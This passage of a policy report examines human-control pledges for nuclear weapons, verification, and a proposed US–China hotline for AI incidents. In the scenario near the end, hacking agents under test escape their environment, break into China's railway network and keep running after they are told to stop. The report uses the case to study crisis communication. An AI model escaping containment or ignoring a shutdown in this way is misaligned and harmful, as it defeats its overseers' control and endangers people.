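The main argument for automatic retaliation is that it would convince rivals that a state could retaliate even after losing its leaders. These experiments do not test that argument, because Putin's threat in the scenario protects a conquest, and the question is whether he would really risk nuclear war over Estonia. They also do not examine whether leaders with an automatic system would wait longer after a doubtful warning. Finally, participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat and that the automated system was switched on, which a rival might not believe in a real crisis.

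The results suggest that a state might also want automation to frighten others into accepting its gains. But explicit nuclear threats of either kind made the public more willing to raise defence spending and led them to see Russia as more dangerous. In the first survey, automation also increased the perceived risk of an accidental launch by about 13 percentage points. This fear of an accident might discourage a government from automating its weapons, or attract one that wants its rivals to be afraid.

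### What the nuclear states have promised

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that there must be "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also called for careful thought about the risks of military AI. The statement on human control covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so either country could add AI to its warning systems or war planning without contradicting it. That is narrower than a commitment to limit AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which is how Schwartz and Horowitz describe it. The leaders did not define its terms or agree on a way to verify compliance.

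The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, collects the wording of each state's commitment. Several states made theirs in documents for review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

| State | Statement | What people are to control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
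| United Kingdom and France | Joint paper with the United States, August 2022 | All actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
| China | Statement with the United States, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Russia | Report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Human judgement plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" |
| India | Statement in Geneva, February 2026 | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" |
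| Pakistan | Comment on a UN resolution | Supports "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons |

The fact sheet lists no commitment from Israel or North Korea. The missing North Korean pledge matters more for automatic retaliation, because Horowitz expects North Korea to be among the states tempted by it.

The Biden administration promised in 2022 to keep a human "in the loop", and the Trump administration repeated the promise in 2026 in similar words. China widened its position in a November 2025 white paper, which called for human control of "all relevant weapons systems". Russia's wording is the hardest to interpret, since human judgement could play a decisive role in designing an automatic system that later fires by itself. Russia has also opposed using the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly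 define it.

The lack of definitions is a problem for the other pledges too. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025) notes that states have no shared understanding of "human control" or "human-in-the-loop". Under a definition the US Defense Department adopted in 2012, a person is "in the loop" if the weapon needs an operator to select and authorise its targets. A person who can only stop the weapon is "on the loop". Another government could use "human control" to mean either arrangement.

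### From the sensor to the order

A launch decision depends on a series of earlier judgements. The sequence below is simplified, and the details differ between countries.

| Step | What AI could do | Does the Biden–Xi statement cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites or radars detect a possible attack | Identify the signal as a missile launch | No |
| Duty officers judge whether it is real | Combine the sensor data and estimate a probability | No |
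| Advisers brief the leader | Summarise intelligence and predict the enemy's next move | No |
| Planners present options | Write the options, rank them and leave some out | No |
| The leader decides | Answer questions or recommend an option | Yes, a person must decide |
| The command system sends the order | Choose routes and deliver the message | Unclear |
| Crews launch the weapons | Replace the crew | Unclear |

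Suppose that during a crisis a satellite reports several launches. Software trained on simulated attacks puts the chance of a real attack at 94%, and the duty officers accept the figure. Another program drafts three possible responses: a large nuclear strike, a small nuclear strike, and an attack on the enemy's command centres with conventional missiles. The president has eight minutes and chooses the small nuclear strike. A person made the decision, as the Biden–Xi statement requires, but the president never saw a fourth option, which was to wait three minutes for the ground radars.

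The president could still have asked about other options or doubted the 94% probability. Leaders have always depended on what their staff tell them, but AI could add errors that are harder to notice, because the same faulty data might affect both the probability and the options. Automation bias would also make people less likely to question either.

The launch process is already partly automated. In the American system, a person must activate an emergency action message, but the system then automatically delivers the launch order to commanders. The president still makes the decision, but a faulty system could send the message to the wrong forces or keep a later cancellation from arriving in time.

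The wording that the United States, Britain and France agreed in 2022 covers much more of this sequence than the Biden–Xi statement does, because it includes "informing" a decision. It would seem to cover a warning system or a list of options. However, human "involvement" is a weak requirement. An officer with thirty seconds to approve a machine's assessment would be involved but might have no practical way to check it.

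The pledges concern a government's control over its own nuclear weapons, and none restrains attacks on another state's NC3. A government could keep them and still use AI agents to search a rival's command network for weaknesses, or send autonomous drones against its early-warning radars. Either might convince the rival that a nuclear attack was coming. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) includes AI-guided attacks on nuclear infrastructure among the reasons why keeping a human in the loop is necessary but insufficient.

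### Proposals to extend the pledge

Kimball, of the Arms Control Association, wants the major nuclear-armed states to make the principle a formal commitment, preferably a binding one. The commitment would be most useful if it also covered warning and planning. For example, states could require that two kinds of sensor detect an attack before anyone tells the leader it is confirmed, or that every list of options include waiting. Officers could apply such rules without agreeing on a definition of AI. Making the existing wording binding would change much less, since most of the states that would sign already say they follow it.

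Kimball also proposes "automated 'firebreaks'" inside command systems, technical barriers that would stop AI from taking actions that lead to nuclear escalation. Unlike the firebreaks between kinds of war, these barriers would not depend on leaders' restraint. A simple barrier, such as no electronic connection between an AI planning tool and the network that sends launch orders, is fairly easy to understand and test. Software designed to recognise escalatory actions would be much less reliable, because it would have to predict how a rival would interpret, say, an attack on a satellite that serves both conventional and nuclear forces. Experts disagree about such questions.

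Kimball also proposes that states stop planning for prompt nuclear retaliation. This would reduce the danger at every step, because officers would have time to find a software error before it did harm. But a vulnerable state has more reason to reject this proposal than any of the others. Under the simple model, that state would first need forces that could survive an attack.

Horowitz thinks states might find it easiest to share methods that make nuclear weapons safer without making them more effective. The model is the permissive action link, an electronic lock that prevents unauthorised use of a weapon. Horowitz admits that nobody yet knows what the AI equivalent would be. States could share a set of tests for false alarms, but tests that helped a rival improve its warning system could also reveal how to fool the system.

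Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, emphasises limits that states impose on themselves, because international restrictions on AI would be hard to verify. Lin also suggests using AI to strengthen human oversight. A program might, for instance, check whether a briefing had left out evidence against an attack. A government can adopt self-imposed limits for its own safety without long negotiations, but a future government can drop them just as easily, without telling anyone.

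The United States and China may be the most promising pair for a wider agreement, since they have already issued one joint statement. In September 2026 the Washington think tank Brookings published *Advancing human control of military AI*, which pairs American and Chinese perspectives on steps the two countries could take regarding acceptable uses of AI in national security. The same month, Kimball urged Presidents Trump and Xi to use their Washington summit to start talks on AI in nuclear systems. A deal between them would leave out Russia, which has Poseidon, and North Korea, which has made no pledge. According to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear powers were not actively discussing how to put the principle into practice in July 2026.

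### What could be verified

An outsider cannot see whether a command system can launch weapons without a person. A state could invite foreign officers to watch a crew turn its keys in an exercise. This would show that people can launch the missiles, but it would not rule out a separate automatic system. Inspecting the software would be more informative, but it has the same drawbacks as inspecting a drone's code. Hardly any state would also let a rival study the network that controls its nuclear weapons.

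Uncrewed vehicles are easier to observe. Nilsen used Russian military blogs to report the *Khabarovsk*'s first voyage the day after it sailed, although neither the shipyard nor Russian state media had announced it. Satellites can monitor ports, test ranges and unusual storage buildings, but they cannot show whether a particular drone is carrying a nuclear warhead. A ban that allowed conventional drones of the same type would therefore need inspections. A ban on an entire type of vehicle would be simpler to check, but states would have to give up the conventional versions too.

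Kimball proposes that military officials report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, and that independent auditors check their practices. Foreign auditors seem unlikely to gain access, but domestic auditors with security clearances could examine the systems and publish a short summary. This could include, for example, how many people have to confirm a warning and whether they practise rejecting false ones. A rival would have little reason to trust the summary on its own, but inconsistencies between reports from different years might reveal a change that the government had not announced.

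Horowitz and Scharre point out that some states may not need verification, because a government that wants people in control of its nuclear weapons for its own reasons can keep its promise whether or not its rivals keep theirs. This reasoning fits the United States well, since the country has many ways to retaliate and little to gain from an automatic trigger. The reasoning is less reassuring for a government that fears losing its leaders in the first minutes of a war and so has a motive to build one, and perhaps to hide it.

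## Hotlines and incident channels between the United States and China

If a government's software attacks another country without orders, the government will want to tell that country it didn't order the attack before that country retaliates. A crisis channel is an agreed way to get such a message quickly to someone who can act on it. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set one up for AI incidents. They already had telephone links for other emergencies, but Chinese officials have sometimes refused American calls.

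### From slow letters to the 1963 hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington and Moscow had no fast way to write to each other. A long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about twelve hours to reach President Kennedy. Because the usual route was too slow, Khrushchev went on Moscow radio two days later to announce that he would withdraw the missiles.

The delay was especially dangerous during incidents that nobody had ordered. On 27 October an American U-2 plane, sent to collect traces of Soviet nuclear tests, lost its way near the North Pole and strayed over eastern Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. Khrushchev wrote the next day that his forces could easily have taken it for a nuclear bomber. Kennedy sent his regrets and an explanation long after the plane had landed.

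The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct link in June 1963, and it opened that August. The link, nicknamed the "red telephone", used teleprinters. Each side typed messages in its own language and the other translated them, which left a written record and gave leaders time to think.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow proved useful in June 1967, during the Six-Day War. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate. The message was easy to believe because Soviet forces could watch where the planes went, but a claim that software acted without orders is much harder to check.

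### Calls that nobody answered

The United States and China agreed on a hotline between their presidents in 1998 and one between their defence ministries in 2008. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, then the senior White House official for Asia, said that the few times Washington had used the hotline, it had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. China said it was a civilian weather craft that the wind had blown off course. Crisis channels are meant to carry such claims, but Beijing refused when the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers.

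American officials regard silence itself as dangerous, because commanders who hear nothing have to guess. How Beijing makes decisions partly explains China's silence. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) cites Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". Low-ranking officers have little freedom to act before then.

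China may also leave calls unanswered on purpose. Some Chinese analysts compare crisis channels to seat belts that encourage a driver to speed. They argue that if American officers can always phone to explain a near miss, they may send more ships and aircraft close to China's coast. Refusing a call is also a form of protest. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023, China's defence ministry said it had refused a call because the shootdown had not created the right atmosphere for talks.

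If China leaves calls unanswered mainly because its decisions are slow, a channel could ask less of the person who receives the message. A duty officer who only has to acknowledge a written text and pass it on does not need to wait for a policy decision. If the silence is deliberate, better equipment will not help. The balloon case fits both explanations, and most accounts of unanswered calls come from Americans.

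The contacts do resume. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to restart military talks, and the two defence chiefs spoke the following April, as Robertson (2024) reported in *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*. But if a channel works in calm periods and closes after an incident, governments lose it when they most need it.

### What the two governments put in writing in 2026

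American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and a few weeks later Ruhl (2024) argued for a hotline in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel lapsed with the change of American administration. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* (2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue.

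In September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) reports that American officials proposed a dialogue through which the two countries would notify each other of AI-related national security incidents. Bessent described the aim as "moving from opaque to more transparency". China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during that month's trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

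On the night of 25 September, after the visit ended, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). It announced a dialogue and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using the abbreviation for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the Chinese State Council's text alongside it. The two texts nearly match, but the Chinese one uses "AI" throughout. Yet the White House said both sides had agreed to the new name, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The next exchange is due "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one.

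Lonergan classifies these steps as confidence-building measures. They do not limit either country's AI, change the balance of power between the two, or provide for enforcement or verification.

Officials have said more aloud than either government has written down.

| Subject | In the governments' written statements | In officials' spoken remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Both: exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI | Bessent: it will cover assessing advanced models before release |
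| Channel | Both: a channel for AI incidents | Bessent: rapid warnings about serious incidents |
| Human control | China, September: AI "must be kept under human control" | Bessent, November: people must be involved in military decisions that use AI |

Bessent made his remarks about the dialogue and the channel in a speech on 10 November, which EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) describes. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he spoke to CNBC the day after the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and said they had agreed people should always be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI.

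The official Chinese account is more general. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), the state news agency Xinhua reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The article mentions no agreement on military decisions. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on guardrails but does not include its text.

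Bessent's wording also shifted during the interview, from "any military decisions" to "major military actions" and finally to launching a "major military operation". An armed patrol vessel that fires on a coastguard ship would break the first version of the rule but probably not the last. The 2024 Biden–Xi statement covers only nuclear weapons, but both governments issued it in agreed wording. Until Beijing confirms Bessent's account, it is better evidence of what Washington wants than of what China has accepted.

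### Whether the November exchange took place

On 17 November, two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the talks were still to come. The presidents discussed AI at the meeting, but Xinhua's account mentions neither the dialogue nor the channel. The public record therefore does not show whether officials held the promised exchange, at the summit or separately.

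There is no public sign that the channel is working yet. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described it as still under development. Neither government had said who would staff it or what would follow an alert, and Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to trigger one.

Which officials answer a channel may matter as much as when it opens. The 2026 talks have run partly through trade negotiators. In 2024 the White House National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States, and the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led for China. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that China treated the 2024 talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the Americans focused on managing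 the technology's risks. A channel run by economic officials might survive a dispute over Taiwan better than a military one. But a Treasury official who received an alert at night would have to find someone who knew what the country's hackers were doing.

### Proposals from American and Chinese experts

The September agreements followed recommendations from participants in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Baptista and Chen describe two sets of proposals, by Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University.

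Sisson wants only people to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) or its strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants explicit rules that bar AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems, along with protection for energy, finance and healthcare. Jiang also asks for a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries do not use the same words for different degrees of autonomy.

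Sisson's rule still lets a government attack NC3 if a person gives the order, so it would do little to reduce the danger that the target mistakes such an attack for preparation for a nuclear strike. It would, however, give both sides a clear reason to stop an agent that strayed towards these networks. It could also discourage honest reporting, because a government that reported a runaway agent would be admitting that it had broken its promise not to let a machine start such an attack. The agreement should therefore treat a prompt report as compliance, much as some airlines encourage pilots to report their own mistakes by not punishing them.

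Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, but the general idea has support on both sides. An article from CISS, Tsinghua University's security studies centre, argues that AI-enabled cyber incidents "could easily be misinterpreted as intentional escalation". A Chinese expert quoted in *China US launch AI dialogue* calls a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic and prefers narrow steps such as incident channels and joint or parallel exercises. In the United States, the R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* opposes any enforceable limit on American AI but supports crisis channels because they impose no such limit.

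The disagreement is mostly about how much the talks should attempt. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* rejects the view that they should aim for constraints on both countries' models. It also doubts that the next phase can produce a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on cyber operations and military escalation. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a standing dialogue that draws on the two countries' maritime talks. They argue that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. The maritime talks have lasted, with interruptions, but they did not help when the two countries' aircraft collided in 2001.

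### An incident hour by hour

Suppose an American company is testing several hundred AI agents on hacking tasks. Some of the agents get out of the test environment and break into the network that schedules China's freight trains. The Chinese army moves troops and mobile missiles on the same railways, and that week it is holding exercises near Taiwan.

Railway engineers in China are the first to notice the intrusion. Within an hour they know that hundreds of coordinated intruders are working from an American data centre, and they have told a ministry. They disconnect part of the network, and trains begin to stop.

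In the second hour, the company's staff notice the strange traffic and end the test, but agents that have taken over servers elsewhere keep running. The company's lawyers want to know what happened before anyone speaks to the government, so the White House doesn't hear about it until the fourth hour.

American officials still cannot say that nobody ordered the attack. They first have to ask the intelligence agencies and the military's cyber force whether any of them has an operation against Chinese railways, and few people are allowed to know the answer. The answer may also be awkward, because an American agency could have been spying on the same network for years in an operation unrelated to the agents the engineers found.

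The first message goes out in the fifth hour. According to Baptista and Chen, a hotline would let a government say that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. At this stage the government can safely say only that it is still investigating, because a confident claim that turned out to be false would do lasting damage. In May 1960 the United States said that a U-2 missing over the Soviet Union was a weather plane, and Khrushchev then revealed that the Soviets had captured the pilot. The message can also say that officials have ordered the company to stop its agents, list the internet addresses and stolen accounts the agents are using, and promise another message in two hours.

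During those five hours, the Chinese army sends some missile launchers out by road because it cannot rely on the railway. American satellites detect the movement, and American officers must decide whether China is protecting its missiles or preparing to use them. Meanwhile, China's defensive software may start to attack the servers from which the agents are working. Jiang warns of this kind of exchange, in which one side's automatic defence looks to the other like an attack. Washington could reduce that risk by stating in its message that it will not object if China blocks the listed addresses. China could use the same channel to explain that it is moving the launchers because it cannot rely on the railway.

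By the twelfth hour, Chinese engineers have tried the list of addresses. If the intrusion stops, the message has been useful even to an official who did not believe the explanation. If new intruders keep appearing from addresses that were not on the list, China cannot yet tell whether the Americans have lost control of the agents or are lying.

### Evidence that nobody gave the order

A denial alone is weak evidence, as it was for the patrol vessel. Help in stopping the attack is stronger evidence, because a guilty government would have to give up its own operation to provide it.

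Some invented numbers show the difference. Chinese officials begin with a 30% estimate that nobody ordered the intrusion. They think an innocent government would call within a few hours 90% of the time, and a guilty one 60%. After a call, their estimate rises only to 39%:

P(not ordered given call) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.39

Now suppose that, among governments that call, 70% of innocent ones and 5% of guilty ones would also hand over a list that lets China expel the intruders. If the list works, the estimate rises to 90%:

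P(not ordered given call and list) = (0.3 × 0.9 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.05) = 0.90

Under the same assumptions, having a channel also has a drawback. If no call comes, the estimate falls from 30% to about 10%, because China expected an innocent government to use the line. An innocent government that is slow to call, perhaps because a company has told it nothing, would look guiltier than it would without a hotline. Both sides should therefore agree in advance not to treat silence in the first day as evidence of guilt.

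Better evidence takes longer and reveals more.

| Evidence | When it could arrive | Could a guilty government supply it? | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| A denial | Hours | Easily | Almost nothing |
| Addresses and accounts the agents are using | Hours | Only by giving up its own operation | Some of the agents' methods |
| Records of the agents' tasks and reasoning | Days | Yes, by forging or selecting them | The company's secrets and weaknesses |
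| An independent investigation | Weeks | With difficulty | The same, to more people |

Investigators published their report on the Hugging Face attack about six weeks afterwards. In the railway case, a report that took this long would come far too late to affect the first decisions, but it could still help the two governments decide later whether to punish anyone or resume normal contacts.

### Secrets and refusals

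Warning a rival about faulty software can also expose how a government learned of it. If American spies noticed the agents because they were already watching the railway network, a detailed warning would reveal that surveillance, and China would close the gap they were using. China would have a similar problem if it asked for help, because naming the damaged systems would show which ones its army depends on. A short standard form with a category of target, a time and a list of addresses would reveal less than a conversation between worried officials, but a government might still reasonably stay silent about a small incident to protect a valuable source.

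The refusal to answer is the most serious weakness, and a good design could only partly make up for it in the railway case. If Freeman is right, five hours is too short for the Chinese leadership to agree on a reply, but most of the American message is useful without one. The engineers could have the list of addresses they need within minutes if the duty officer had standing permission to pass on technical warnings. The part about the missile launchers does need a reply from someone senior, which might not come in time.

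Routine use would also help. Operators of the 1963 hotline sent each other test messages around the clock, so they would have discovered a broken or unattended line long before a crisis. In *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. The institute has tried to build some of that habit through unofficial meetings in Shanghai and Beijing, which Kelly and Beall describe in *Ahead of Beijing*. The meetings were meant to test ideas and find common ground on the loss of control over AI. On the official channel, the two governments could exchange daily test messages and occasionally hold an exercise with an invented incident. If China stopped answering the tests, the United States would at least know that it could not count on the line.

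Political pressure can still break habits. China refused the call in 2023 after taking part in years of defence talks. The United States can damage trust as well. BigGo Finance reports that Washington tightened restrictions on AI chip exports just before the Shenzhen meeting. On 28 September a Chinese spokesperson tied the dialogue to a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). A government that ties the dialogue to the wider relationship may suspend it when relations deteriorate.

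### Incidents that start in a company

In the railway case, the company delayed the United States by about two hours, and the delay could easily have been two days. A channel between governments therefore needs a second channel between each government and its own companies, with a deadline for reporting an escaped system and an official who can take the call at night. Companies will be slow to report if the report could be used against them in court. Governments could offer some legal protection for prompt warnings, although the victims would not welcome it.

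A foreign government may also doubt that a private company acted on its own. Chinese officials know that American AI companies work for the US military, and Americans point out that Chinese companies work for China's. Sharing information that stops the attack temporarily avoids this problem, because the information is useful no matter who was responsible.

Responding over a hotline is much harder when nobody controls the software. If criminals in a third country downloaded a Chinese model, removed its safeguards and used it to shut down an American port, the developer would have no records of the attack and no way to stop it, and Beijing might learn of it from the news. China could truthfully say only that it had not ordered the attack and did not know who had. It could still help by sharing what the developer knows about how the model behaves and how to detect it. Bessent speaks of warnings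 about each country's own models, but the September texts mention only "incidents", so it is unclear whether either government would have to say anything in such a case.
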